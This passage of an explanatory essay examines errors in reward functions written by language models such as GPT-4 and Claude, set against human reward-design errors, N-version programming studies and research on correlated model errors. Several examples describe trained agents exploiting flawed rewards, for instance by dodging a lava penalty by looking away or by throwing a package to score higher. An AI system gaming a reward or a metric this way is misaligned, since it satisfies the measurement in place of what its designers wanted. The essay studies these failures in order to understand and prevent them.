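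Xie and colleagues found that running GPT-4's reward code and sending the error messages back to the model cut the error rate from 10% to nearly zero. This catches code that crashes, but not code that looks up a missing entry without raising an error.

People can also mislead a language model through the data they supply. In the puzzle KeyCorridor, the supplied data included written descriptions of events, some of which reported progress with irrelevant objects. When Wang and colleagues removed the descriptions, the average success rate after revision rose from 55.2% to 86.8% over five runs. After inspecting the code, they concluded that the descriptions had encouraged overly specific rewards. The same descriptions might well have misled a human designer too.

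Human readers can misread generated code as well. The final function for DoorKey-8×8 records the furthest the agent has travelled across each room, and Wang and colleagues list this among the changes that guide exploration. But the printed code stores this distance and never uses it to change the reward. The policy reached 99% success with the game's own reward, two one-time bonuses and a penalty for staying in one place too long. Like terms in some of GPT-4's functions, the progress term follows a familiar convention but has no effect.

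### Why similar success rates don't mean similar errors

Wang and colleagues also trained policies on human-designed rewards with tuned bonuses. The table gives success rates at the end of training, averaged over ten runs. "Revised" means after Claude's rewrites.

| Puzzle | No shaping | Claude, first attempt | Claude, revised | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 64.3% | 88.8% | 63.6% |
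| DoorKey-5×5 | 99.8% | 85.3% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| DoorKey-8×8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100.0% |
| UnlockPickup | 0.1% | 15.8% | 24.3% | 18.9% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| BlockedUnlockPickup | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |
| MultiRoom | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| ObstructedMaze | 0.5% | 7.4% | 6.6% | 6.5% |

Across the nine puzzles, the results for Claude's first attempts have a correlation of 0.95 with the results for the human rewards. Much of this reflects how hard the puzzles are, since even the results with no shaping have a correlation of 0.64 with the human results. The high correlation therefore does not by itself show that Claude and the human designers make the same errors.

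Subtracting the no-shaping results from both columns doesn't solve the problem, because the remaining gains also have a correlation of about 0.95. This is mostly due to DoorKey-8×8, where shaping helps a great deal. Bonuses can only help where there are subgoals to reward and the agent has some chance of reaching them, whoever writes them. In BlockedUnlockPickup, the agent has to move a ball, fetch a key, open a door and pick up a box, and no method reached 1%. A flawless reward function might do no better there.

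FourRooms looks like the best candidate for a shared error, because Claude's rewards and the human designers' rewards both did worse than no added reward. Wang and colleagues suggest that Claude's bonuses interfered with exploration. But they also tried random network distillation, an automatic method that rewards the agent for reaching unfamiliar situations and uses no information about the task. With an untuned setting, it succeeded only 6.1% of the time. Several kinds of extra reward seem to hurt in this puzzle, so the human and generated rewards could both do badly without sharing a particular mistake.

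Task difficulty can't fully explain the low success rates in KeyCorridor. Claude's first attempts and the human rewards both succeeded about 30% of the time, while the revised rewards reached 86.7%. But the standard deviation was 37 percentage points for Claude and 18 for the human rewards. Claude wrote a new function for each run, and an average of 31% with that much spread must combine some functions that worked well with many that barely worked. The human results were more consistently mediocre. A function that rewards wandering could produce a 30% success rate, and so could one that gives the agent no help between the key and the door, so similar averages don't show that the designs had the same flaws.

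The two differ most on DoorKey-8×8. Claude's first attempts averaged 58.3%, with a standard deviation of 47 points. That is close to the largest possible for that average, so most functions either worked or failed almost completely. To test whether the reward functions or chance caused this spread, Wang and colleagues trained policies on five of Claude's functions, using the same five random seeds for each. They estimate that the choice of function explained 96% of the variance, with an uncertainty interval of 66% to 100%.

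The human rewards succeeded 100% of the time on this puzzle, where Claude rewarded the agent for every step forward. So Claude made a classic human error that the human designers avoided here, or at least avoided in any form that did visible damage. This is some evidence against shared errors, but the comparison isn't fair because the human bonuses had been tuned and Claude's functions were first drafts. The human designers' first drafts might also have rewarded the agent for holding the key.

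Wang and colleagues labelled only Claude's functions, so their audit can't show which mistakes the human rewards contained. They also tried Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4 on a few tasks and found that more than one model's first attempts were unreliable. With three runs per task, that trial is too small to compare the models' errors.

### A speed penalty that spares the fastest spins

Some errors become visible only when you put numbers into the reward function, because the terms look like human conventions. One example is a harsher version of the angular velocity penalty described near the start, which shrinks as a block spins faster. Ma and colleagues print this version with the feedback that GPT-4 received before writing it.

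GPT-4's first function rewarded the robot hand only for matching the target orientation. During training, the average value of this reward soon levelled off at a little over 0.3, while the number of consecutive successes kept rising, to a maximum of 9.29. GPT-4 described the reward as mostly adequate and proposed adding a penalty for large angular velocities to "reinforce stable spinning behavior". When the speed ω was above 5, the new code deducted

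exp(−10(ω − 5))

The table compares this with 1 minus the same expression, which would have done what GPT-4 described.

| Speed ω | GPT-4's penalty | A penalty that grows with speed |
|---|---|---|
| 5.1 | 0.37 | 0.63 |
| 5.5 | 0.007 | 0.993 |
| 6 | 0.00005 | 0.99995 |

At a speed of 5.1, the penalty cancels the reward from an average step, but at 6 it is negligible. A hand that is already spinning the block slightly too fast can therefore escape the penalty by spinning it faster.

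GPT-4 penalised speed with a decaying exponential. That shape suits a reward for closeness, but a penalty on speed has to grow with speed, and this one shrank. GPT-4 didn't always make this mistake. Its penalty on a humanoid's effort was exp(E/5), where E is the size of the motor commands, so it grew with effort.

Yet the score rose from 9.29 to 10.43 after GPT-4 added the penalty. Perhaps the hand rarely turned the block faster than 5, so the penalty hardly mattered. Or the steep penalty just above 5 may have kept a slow policy from speeding up, as it was meant to do. Luck could also explain part of the rise, because Eureka keeps the best of 16 candidates and the winner is likely to have had a good training run. The task metric didn't reveal the mistake, so Eureka could carry it into later rounds. The weaker version of the penalty has the same shape and comes from the same task, so it might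 be derived from this one.

The orientation reward in the same function also mistakenly measures the error as |d − 1|/2, where d is again the dot product of the two quaternions. This formula gives the largest error when d = −1, but d = −1, like d = 1, means a perfect match, so a perfectly placed block can earn almost nothing. GPT-4 made a different mistake with d in the negatively correlated reward.

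### Which of these errors people also make

Omissions are harder to classify than bad formulas. *Auto MC-Reward (2023)* describes a system in which one language model writes rewards for the video game Minecraft and another studies the failed attempts. The first reward function ignored lava, and the agent burned to death. After feedback from the second model, the reward-writing model added a penalty for lava that stays in the agent's field of view. Because this penalty depends on seeing lava rather than touching it, the agent could avoid the penalty by looking away.

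Human designers also forget important outcomes, an error Knox and colleagues look for in human-written driving rewards. But anyone who has played much Minecraft knows about lava, so a player writing this reward might well have remembered it.

Sometimes it isn't clear that an omission is an error. On a door-opening task, Xie and colleagues found that GPT-4 had left out the last stage of the human reward, in which the robot steadies the door. The policy learned better without that stage and finished the task in a slightly different way. The omission is a mistake only if someone wanted the door steadied. In another case, the researchers asked for a reward that would make a four-legged robot lie down, and it lay the wrong way up. The instruction hadn't specified which way up, so a human programmer given only that sentence might have made the same error.

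The table sorts the clearer cases by whether the human studies described so far contain the same kind of error.

| Error | Example in generated code | Human counterpart | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady payments outweigh the goal | 0.02 for each step forward | An agent that drinks forever | Shared kind |
| An important outcome is missing | No penalty for lava | Driving rewards that ignore comfort | Shared kind |
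| Badly chosen weights | A drawer term worth 2,400 points | Crash penalties that are far too small | Shared kind |
| Invented data | A lookup of an entry that doesn't exist | None documented | Looks specific to models |
| Wrong action numbers | Turning mistaken for moving | None documented | Looks specific to models |
| A penalty that works backwards | The speed penalty on the robot hand | None documented | Unclassified |
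| A misused rotation formula | A dot product treated as a distance | None documented | Unclassified |

The last two remain unclassified because a mathematical slip could cause them without any confusion about the software, and people make such slips too. For example, an engineer could easily forget the "1 −" in a penalty.

Even the label "looks specific to models" is weak, because the evidence about people would probably not show these errors even if people made them. Participants in the study by Booth and colleagues only filled in four numbers, so they could not invent a data entry or confuse two actions. Knox and colleagues reviewed published reward functions, which engineers had already debugged until their agents learned something. Researchers publish and count the first drafts of language models, but hardly anyone publishes a person's first draft. Human programmers may often look up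 the wrong entry and quickly fix it.

Booth and colleagues found that many participants tuned their rewards too closely to the algorithm they were using. A model that writes a single draft can't make this error, because it never sees training results. Eureka can make it, because it selects rewards by how well they work with one algorithm and one set of training settings.

### Giving people and models the same task

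No published study appears to give people and language models the same reward-design task and compare their errors. The closest is *Can we use LLMs to bootstrap reinforcement learning?* (2025), which is about digital programmes for changing health behaviour. It involves estimating a reward function, not writing one as code.

The researchers had data from real participants in several behaviour-change studies, and they collected invented samples of behaviour from people and from language models. From each set of samples, they estimated a reward function and a transition function, which gives the probability of each possible next state. They compared these estimates with the ones based on real behaviour, using the L1 error, which measures absolute differences. The estimates from the best language models were about as accurate as those from people.

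People and language models both struggled with one of the behaviour-change studies. People's estimates of its rewards were worse than using the average reward everywhere, and their estimates of its transitions were worse than assuming that every next state was equally likely. Only one language model beat the simple baselines. Again, this could be because the study was hard.

The L1 error also does not show whether an estimate is too high or too low. If the true reward is 0.5, a person who estimates 0.7 and a model that estimates 0.3 have the same L1 error. Correlating the signed errors across states and actions would show whether people and models tend to be wrong in the same direction. This is possible here because real behaviour provides a reference, which a robot's reward function usually lacks.

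Studies of generated reward code generally use existing rewards as the human baseline. *RDA (2026)*, a recent system for generating rewards, uses the dense rewards that come with its benchmarks as its main human baseline. For robot arms, these typically combine distance terms with success bonuses, and for humanoids they include terms for balance, tracking objects and closeness to the goal. Ma and colleagues and Xie and colleagues also used the benchmarks' own rewards, with training settings chosen to suit those rewards. This comparison is a reasonable test of which reward trains the better policy, but it shows little about who makes which mistakes, because the people who wrote the benchmark rewards worked at another time, had different information, and kept only the version they liked best.

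A better test would be fairly easy to run, because Booth and colleagues have published their data, the correct reward for their grid world is known, and each participant's answer is four numbers. A researcher could give language models the same instructions, calculate the best policy for each answer, and check whether the models fail as often as the participants, 53% of whom failed. The researcher would learn more by also checking whether the models fail in the same layouts and with the same behaviour, such as standing at the water and drinking.

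A recent model may have already read the correct reward function, because the paper that contains it has been online since 2023. The researcher would therefore have to disguise the task and give the new version to people as well. The new version could involve a robot that can work only while its battery is charged, and whose battery goes flat at random.

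## When a shared source makes errors coincide

If that test found people and models failing on many of the same tasks, some of the overlap would be due to chance. Two designers who each get 30% of tasks wrong will both be wrong on about 9% of them if their errors are independent. If they tended to make the same errors, the overlap would be larger than that.

Call the human designer h and the model m, and let pₕ and pₘ be their probabilities of making a reward error on a particular task. Assume they work separately, so that both err on that task with probability pₕ × pₘ. Averaged over all tasks, this is

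P(both err) = E[pₕpₘ] = E[pₕ]E[pₘ] + Cov(pₕ, pₘ)

where E is the average over tasks. The covariance is positive if the human tends to err on the same tasks as the model.

For example, suppose that both designers always err on the same 20% of tasks, and that each independently has a 0.125 chance of erring on each other task. Each designer then errs on 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125 = 30% of tasks. Both err on 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125² = 21.25% of tasks, compared with 9% if all their errors were independent. The difference, 12.25 percentage points, is the covariance of their errors.

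This matters to an engineer who uses a model's reward function to check her own. If their errors were independent, the model would be right on 70% of the tasks she gets wrong. In the example it is right on only 29% of them, although its overall error rate is the same. The two designers never communicate. Their errors coincide because they have a common cause, meaning a shared source that makes two outcomes occur together although neither causes the other.

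### Programs that fail on the same inputs

Software engineers ran into this problem decades ago with N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program from one specification and the system runs every version and uses the majority's output. Engineers hope that different teams' bugs will rarely coincide. In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) worked out what happens when bugs do coincide.

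They gave each input x an intensity θ(x), the proportion of programmers whose programs would fail on it. If you pick two programmers at random, the chance that both their programs fail is

E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

When two designers come from the same population, the covariance in the formula above becomes a variance, which can't be negative. So on average their programs fail together at least as often as independent ones would. Eckhardt and Lee proved that the programs fail independently only if θ is the same for every input (ignoring inputs that never occur).

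They compare this to tossing two coins under the same condition, chosen at random from two equally likely ones. Each coin lands tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under the other. Overall, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails 26% of the time rather than the 25% expected if the tosses were independent, even though neither coin affects the other.

The effect can be much larger when failures are rare. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, no program fails on 98.98% of inputs, and only one program in ten fails on even the worst inputs. The average program fails on about 2 inputs in 10,000, but two programs fail together about 145 times as often as they would if their failures were independent. A majority vote among five programs still cuts the failure rate to about a hundredth of a single program's, though with independent failures it would cut it to less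 than a hundred-thousandth.

On inputs where more than half the programmers fail, adding versions makes a wrong majority more likely. In the reward example, a vote among any number of such designers would be wrong on at least 20% of tasks.

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the theory to teams that use different methods. Each method has its own intensity, and the variance becomes a covariance, which can be zero or negative. If one method's programs fail only on long inputs and another's only on short ones, programs from the two methods never fail on the same input, however often each fails alone. *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, by Littlewood, also concludes that forcing designs to differ can in theory make joint failures rarer than they would be if the programs failed independently. Littlewood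 and Miller also showed that when teams make different decisions during development, their programs are likely to behave differently.

For reward design, it matters whether a language model is more like a different method or another programmer from the same population. Its training text is a reason to expect the second, but it isn't conclusive, because the model also makes mistakes that no study has documented in people.

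Testing can make programs more alike too. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines how debugging makes each version more reliable but may reduce the diversity between versions. If an engineer and a model both revise their reward functions until the same task metric looks good, the remaining errors will mostly be ones the metric can't detect.

### Twenty-seven students and forty-eight agents

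Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested the independence assumption on real programmers. 27 students at two American universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The program has to check 15 conditions, many of them geometric, and return 241 results. Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the project with each other but let them consult any reference books.

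Each program first had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a trusted program.

The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as if they had failed independently. On two of those inputs, eight programs failed. Attending the same university didn't explain the shared failures, since all the shared faults in a preliminary analysis appeared in programs from both universities.

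Some students made the same reasoning mistakes. A program can check whether three points lie on a straight line by testing whether the angle they form is 0° or 180°. More than one student forgot the 180° case. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which works in exact arithmetic but not at the limited precision the program used.

GPT-4's mistakes about rotation, described earlier, involve a similar quantity, since the dot product of two quaternions is the cosine of half the angle between the orientations. So GPT-4 and the students made different mistakes with the same piece of mathematics.

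Some supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of making inaccurate statements about it.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment forty years later with coding agents, which are language models with tools for writing and correcting programs. They gave the original specification to agents built on 23 models, and each agent wrote the program in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed the 200 tests and were then run on the million inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently.

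A post on a software-engineering blog, Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), compares the two experiments and separates the agents' programs by language:

| Programs | Joint failures under independence | Actual joint failures |
|---|---|---|
| Students, Pascal (27) | 127 | 1,255 |
| Agents, Pascal (13) | 6 | 426 |
| Agents, Python (18) | 57 | 424 |
| Agents, Rust (17) | 6 | 424 |

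Only 429 inputs made more than one of the agents' programs fail, and the counts for the three languages imply that at least 416 of these made two or more programs fail in every language. Having the agents write in different languages therefore did very little to make their programs fail on different inputs.

Ron and colleagues trace many of the joint failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification, but Knight and Leveson thought that none of the students' shared faults came from ambiguity or other flaws in the specification.

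Voting can still reduce failures when errors are far from independent. The agents' programs individually failed on an average of 387 inputs out of a million, and a vote among three failed on 131. Of the 17,296 possible groups of three, 11,844 never failed.

These counts compare students with students and agents with agents. To find out whether agents fail where people fail, a researcher could run both groups' programs on the same inputs and count how often a student's program and an agent's program fail together. This would directly measure the errors people and models share, although in ordinary code and not in reward functions.

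### What sixteen samples can rule out

The same arithmetic limits the argument by Ma and colleagues, mentioned near the start, that Eureka's 16 samples are very unlikely to all be buggy. Their evidence is that in every environment they tried, at least one of the first 16 functions ran. This supports the argument if "buggy" means that the code crashes, which seems to be what they have in mind.

For reward errors, the argument works only within a single task. If each sample has a probability p of containing an error, all 16 contain one with probability p¹⁶. But p differs between tasks, so the overall figure is the average of p¹⁶, and you can't get it by putting the average p into the formula. In the example at the start of this section, the average is 0.3, and 0.3¹⁶ is about 4 in a billion. The correct calculation is

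0.2 × 1¹⁶ + 0.8 × 0.125¹⁶ ≈ 0.2

On about 20% of tasks, all 16 samples fail. A thousand samples would do no better, because GPT-4 has no chance of writing a sound function for those tasks.

A model that is certain to err is an extreme case. More samples do help in the earlier example, where 99 draws out of 100 contain the misconception. If we treat the 400 functions that Eureka can write over five runs as independent draws, the chance that all of them contain the error is about 2%, and we should expect about four to be sound.

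But Eureka then has to pick a sound function, and it chooses by the task metric. If the metric doesn't detect the error, the four sound functions have no advantage over the other 396. Feedback between rounds helps only with errors that affect the numbers GPT-4 receives. Those numbers will reveal a reward that stalls training, but not a missing penalty for damaging the furniture if the metric also ignores damage.

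*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) measures how much repeated attempts help with ordinary code, using 12 models, 224 programming problems, five programming languages and three styles of prompt. If two programs fail Fᵢ and Fⱼ of a problem's T tests, by chance they should share FᵢFⱼ/T failures on average. For example, two programs that fail 10 and 20 of 100 tests should share 2 failures. Sharing 8 would be about five standard deviations above that.

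Nogueira and colleagues found that programs failed the same tests far more often than they would by chance. A majority vote among five programs raised average reliability, the share of problems solved without failing any test, from 0.88 to 0.91. That was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have given, and the share fell below 30% when all the programs came from one model. Changing the prompt or the programming language mattered much less than changing the model. Eureka's samples also come from one model, although it selects a winner instead of taking a vote.

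### Hard tasks and shared habits

Two designers' errors can coincide because some tasks are hard for everybody, or because both designers learned the same bad habit. Knight and Leveson saw signs that difficulty played a part, since the students gave surprisingly similar answers when asked which parts of the problem had caused the most trouble. But the students were also free to learn their geometry from the same books, so a shared source could have contributed too.

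One way to tell the two causes apart is to look at which mistakes the designers make. Suppose there are five equally tempting ways to get a reward function wrong. If two designers find the task hard but have nothing else in common, then when both err, they'll make the same mistake one time in five. If they make the same mistake four times in five, difficulty alone is a poor explanation.

The same mistake can make two programs fail differently. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, forgetting about 180° caused one program to fail 231 times and another only 37, because the rest of their code was different. Nogueira and colleagues read faulty programs and found that different patterns of failure often had the same cause. Comparing only the behavior of programs or trained policies can therefore miss some shared mistakes.

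A shared mistake doesn't prove that the designers learned it from the same source, either. Each could have arrived at it alone, as with the bonus for holding a key.

Changing the training text would be a better test. A researcher could train two copies of a language model the same way, except that one copy's training text contains no human-written reward code. Both copies would then get the same tasks and prompts, so task difficulty couldn't explain a difference between them. If only the copy that saw human reward code rewards a robot for every step near the goal, it learned the habit from that code. If both do it, that code isn't needed to explain the habit.

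This would be expensive for a large model, and no one appears to have done it. A cheaper experiment would be to train an existing model further on reward functions that contain an unusual mistake, and see whether it repeats the mistake on new tasks. If it did, that would show that a model can pick up reward errors from code, but not that today's models got their errors that way.

### Language models that choose the same wrong answers

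There is much more evidence on whether language models share errors with each other. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used multiple-choice questions, which make it easy to see whether two models choose the same wrong answer. One of their datasets contains 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions from HELM, a set of tests run by Stanford. Each question has three wrong options, so two models picking wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. On average, pairs of models agreed 60% of the time when both were wrong.

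On a second set of questions, most of which have ten options, pairs of models from a group of 349 gave the same answer 42% of the time when both were wrong, compared with about 13% for random guesses. Models from the same company or with the same basic design made more similar errors. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

Kim and colleagues also tried using one model's answers to grade the others. Each grader overestimated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it made the same mistake. An engineer who asks one model to check another model's reward function could have the same problem.

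Random guessing is a poor baseline for how often errors should coincide, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others, and students who haven't revised will often choose the same one. The answer key could also contain mistakes. The most accurate models would then all give the true answer to those questions and be marked wrong, which would make their errors look especially alike.

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, tested how much the baseline matters. They reanalysed the same kind of data using item response theory, a method for analysing exams. In its simplest form, the probability that model j answers question i correctly is

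Φ(aᵢbⱼ + dᵢ)

where bⱼ is the model's ability, dᵢ measures how easy the question is, and aᵢ measures how well the question separates strong models from weak ones. Φ turns the result into a probability. Jo and colleagues then checked how much agreement was left over after taking account of ability and difficulty.

The models' answers were strongly correlated when all questions were assumed to be equally difficult. When difficulty was allowed to vary, the correlations shrank a great deal, and some became slightly negative. The method was applied to each answer option separately, so a wrong option that every model chooses also counts as a difficult item. This weakens the test proposed above, because two designers might make the same mistake only because it is tempting to everyone.

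But allowing for difficulty can also hide a tendency to make the same errors, because if all the models in a study share that tendency, the questions it affects just look hard. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, the correlations between those models nearly disappeared, and when they added other companies' models, the correlations returned. They say they can't tell which explanation is right for the HELM data.

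They also proved that this problem has no purely statistical solution, because any pattern of agreement between models is consistent with independent errors if each model's chance of success can vary freely from one question to the next. The covariance formula at the start of this section has the same limitation. It measures how much pₕ and pₘ vary together, but not whether the cause is hard tasks or shared habits.

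A study of reward errors would therefore need varied designers, such as roboticists, programmers who have never written a reward function, and models trained on different text. If all of them reward a robot for standing still near the goal, the mistake is probably a natural one. If only the roboticists and the models trained on their code do so, the mistake more likely comes from a shared convention.

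### Ten agents worth about 1.4

Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, express correlated errors as an effective number of independent judges. Suppose N judges have errors with the same variance σ², and every pair of judges has error correlation ρ. The variance of their average error is

σ²(1 + (N − 1)ρ)/N

For independent judges it would be σ²/N. The group is therefore as good as

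N_eff = N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent judges. As N grows, N_eff approaches 1/ρ and goes no higher.

Begin and colleagues had ten copies of a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, bet on the answers to questions in a simulated prediction market, where the price of an answer reflects how much the traders believe in it. The copies' errors correlated at about 0.70, so the ten were worth about 1.4 independent judges, and a thousand would be worth about the same. The market was right 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for one copy working alone.

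Models from different families had an average error correlation of 0.40, so ten of them are equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. In the reward example, the correlation between the designers' errors is 0.1225/(0.3 × 0.7), or about 0.58, so 16 such designers are equivalent to about 1.6 independent ones. The formula behind these equivalents is for averaging opinions and doesn't apply directly to Eureka, which picks the best of its samples.

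The questions came from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, so they weren't real forecasting questions. Begin and colleagues acknowledge that using them may have inflated the correlations.

They also changed how the models were trained while keeping the questions the same, which is close to a test that could separate the models' habits from the questions' difficulty. They compared models before and after preference optimisation, a later stage of training that makes a model favour the better of two answers. Among copies of an 8-billion-parameter model, the error correlation rose from 0.56 to 0.80. For a 70-billion-parameter version, it rose from 0.47 to 0.75, even though accuracy also rose, from 67.9% to 78.1%. The questions were no harder after the extra training, so the training itself must have made the copies' errors more alike.

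This finding suggests that training text isn't the only possible source of shared errors. Two companies that trained their models to prefer similar answers could make the models' reward errors more alike, even if the models had been trained on different code. But the experiment compared copies of one model with each other, so it doesn't show whether this kind of training makes models more like people.

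In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of "yes" on 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose outcomes were already known. He measured each error as the forecast minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). The three pairs of models had error correlations between 0.74 and 0.82. Spiro describes the models as "a single oracle with noise" and compares these correlations with values of 0.1 to 0.3 reported for human forecasters in earlier research.

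But both forecasters' errors contain the same outcome, and this alone produces a correlation. Imagine two people who pick random numbers between 0 and 1 without looking at the questions. If half the answers are yes, the outcomes have a variance of 1/4 and each person's numbers have a variance of 1/12. The correlation between their errors is

(1/4)/(1/4 + 1/12) = 0.75

That is about the same as for the three models, although the two people share no beliefs. The models forecast much better than random numbers, so the comparison doesn't explain their correlation away, but it shows that zero is the wrong baseline. Separate correlations for questions that resolved yes and questions that resolved no would be more informative.

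### From models to people

Even strong evidence that models share errors with each other wouldn't show that they share them with people. Two models could both refer to a data entry that doesn't exist, or both confuse turning with moving, while a human designer made neither mistake. An engineer could then easily catch the models' shared errors.

Spiro also compared the models with the Metaculus forecasting community. He sorted questions into five topics, such as technology and health, and calculated how far each group overestimated or underestimated the chance of "yes" in each topic. For questions resolved before ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, the two groups' biases had a correlation of 0.87. Those forecasters could not have been copying ChatGPT, so he suggests that the models inherited human biases from their training data.

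This is the right kind of comparison, but the evidence is weak. A correlation based on five topics can easily be high by chance (here p = 0.053), and for later questions the correlation was −0.28. The shared outcomes are also a problem, because if an unusual number of technology questions happened to resolve no, both people and models would seem too optimistic about technology.

The most relevant evidence from programming comes from *Large Language Models and Simple, Stupid Bugs* (Jesse, Ahmed and colleagues, 2023), a study of mistakes confined to a single statement. It used Codex, an early OpenAI model trained on public code. Codex and similar models helped avoid some of these bugs, but they reproduced known human bugs word for word up to twice as often as they produced the known correct code.

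This shows that a model can make exactly the same mistake as a person. It doesn't show that their errors are correlated, because these are all places where a person is known to have made a mistake. A model that errs on 60% of them could be repeating people's mistakes, or it could err just as often on all code. To tell which, you need to know how often it errs where people got the code right. The model may also have memorised the buggy files, which would be less likely with a reward function for a new robot. Codex is several generations old, so the figure may not hold for current models.

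Models also imitate some human solutions more than others. *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* (Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran, 2024) compared GPT-4's solutions to programming problems with those people had posted online. GPT-4 used a narrower range of algorithms, and more of its solutions were correct and efficient.

Narrowing can make a mistake less common or more common, depending on whether most designers make it. Suppose 40% of human designers make a certain mistake. A model that imitates a random designer makes it 40% of the time, but one that always follows the majority never makes it. If 60% of designers make the mistake, the majority-following model always makes it. That model and a randomly chosen designer then both make the mistake 60% of the time, compared with 36% for the model that imitates a random designer.

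In Wu and colleagues' data, the narrowing was mostly towards good code, perhaps because programming problems come with tests that show people which solutions work. Published reward functions come with no test of whether they express what their designers wanted, and in some fields most of them are wrong. Knox and colleagues checked whether nine driving rewards ranked a crash above staying parked, and seven did. A model that imitated one of those nine at random would repeat the mistake seven times in nine, and one that always followed the majority would repeat it every time.

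## What removes inherited errors and what leaves them in place

Researchers rarely rely on a language model's first draft of a reward function. They score the trained policies, tell the model what went wrong, give it an engineer's code to start from, collect several drafts, or watch videos of the robot. Each of these methods catches some errors and misses others. People design the methods, so a method can miss whatever its designers overlooked.

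### Choosing by the task metric

Eureka keeps the candidate reward function whose policy scores highest on the task metric. This removes errors that lower the score, whether they came from training text, the prompt or a one-off mistake by the model. If the task is for a robot hand to turn a block, and 15 of 16 candidates reward gripping the block while the last one rewards turning it, the policy trained on the last one will probably score highest.

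Longer training is not a substitute for revising the reward function. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, policies trained on Claude's first drafts of the reward function for DoorKey-8×8 succeeded 58.3% of the time after 3,000 attempts and 57.9% after 4,500. On KeyCorridor, the extra attempts raised success from 31.2% to 54.8%, but revising the reward function raised it to 86.7%.

Testing rewards against the metric is a particularly good way to correct badly chosen weights. *Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called URDP, in which a language model chooses the reward terms and a separate program sets their weights. The program uses Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the results so far to pick the next weights to try. On 20 two-handed tasks, URDP's rewards had an average success rate of 67.5%, compared with 46.6%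 for Eureka's. When the researchers had the language model set the weights instead, the scores fell.

Eureka's search made rewards worse on 23% of the Isaac Gym tasks. In three-quarters of these cases, the model had changed only the numbers and kept the same terms. A search that mostly adjusts numbers is unlikely to add a missing term.

Choosing drafts by their score on a metric doesn't remove errors that leave the score unchanged, such as a missing penalty for damaging the furniture, and it can favour errors that raise the score. Suppose one draft in 20 leads a robot to throw a package to its destination, which scores slightly higher than pushing it there. The chance that the best draft has this flaw is 56% (1 − 0.95¹⁶) with 16 independent drafts and 98% with 80.

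The people who create a benchmark usually supply both its human-written reward and its metric, so they can forget the same thing in both. Ma and colleagues treat the metric as the ground truth in their formal set-up, but acknowledge that it may not fully match what people want. Suppose a model's drafts contain 100 errors, 30 of which the metric's designers would also have overlooked. If selection removes 63 of the other 70 and none of those 30, 37 errors remain, and the share that the designers would also have overlooked rises from 30% to 81%.

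### Telling the model what usually goes wrong

Wang and colleagues tested how much information about a failure a model needs to fix it. After each short training run, Claude received one of three kinds of feedback. The simplest contained only the success rate, the average reward and a request for a better reward function. The second added a fixed list of common failure types to avoid. The third also included warnings about the latest run, such as that the agent was hacking the reward.

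| Puzzle | First draft | Numbers only | Numbers and list | Full diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-8×8 | 58.3% | 68.6% | 87.6% | 97.6% |
| KeyCorridor | 31.2% | 11.5% | 70.7% | 86.7% |

When Claude had only the numbers to work from, its revisions on KeyCorridor did about as well as no added reward, which had a success rate of 11.7%. Claude could tell from a low score that something was wrong, but not what to change.

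Each average comes from about ten runs with widely varying results, so some of the gaps could be due to chance. The next table gives the gaps in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Comparison | DoorKey-8×8 | KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|
| Full diagnosis minus numbers only | 29.0 (7.9 to 53.5) | 75.2 (56.0 to 90.7) |
| List minus numbers only | 19.0 (−10.6 to 47.9) | 59.2 (32.1 to 83.5) |
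| Full diagnosis minus list | 10.0 (−1.8 to 30.3) | 16.0 (−13.6 to 46.7) |

Full diagnosis clearly beat numbers alone on both puzzles, and the list clearly beat numbers alone on KeyCorridor. It is unclear whether adding warnings to the list helped on either puzzle. On DoorKey-8×8, one run with the list succeeded only 1% of the time, while the matching run with warnings succeeded every time. The other nine runs with the list averaged about 97%, so the one poor run accounts for nearly all of the gap between the list with and without warnings. Wang and colleagues think the warnings may help in an occasional hard case, but they credit much of the improvement to the list.

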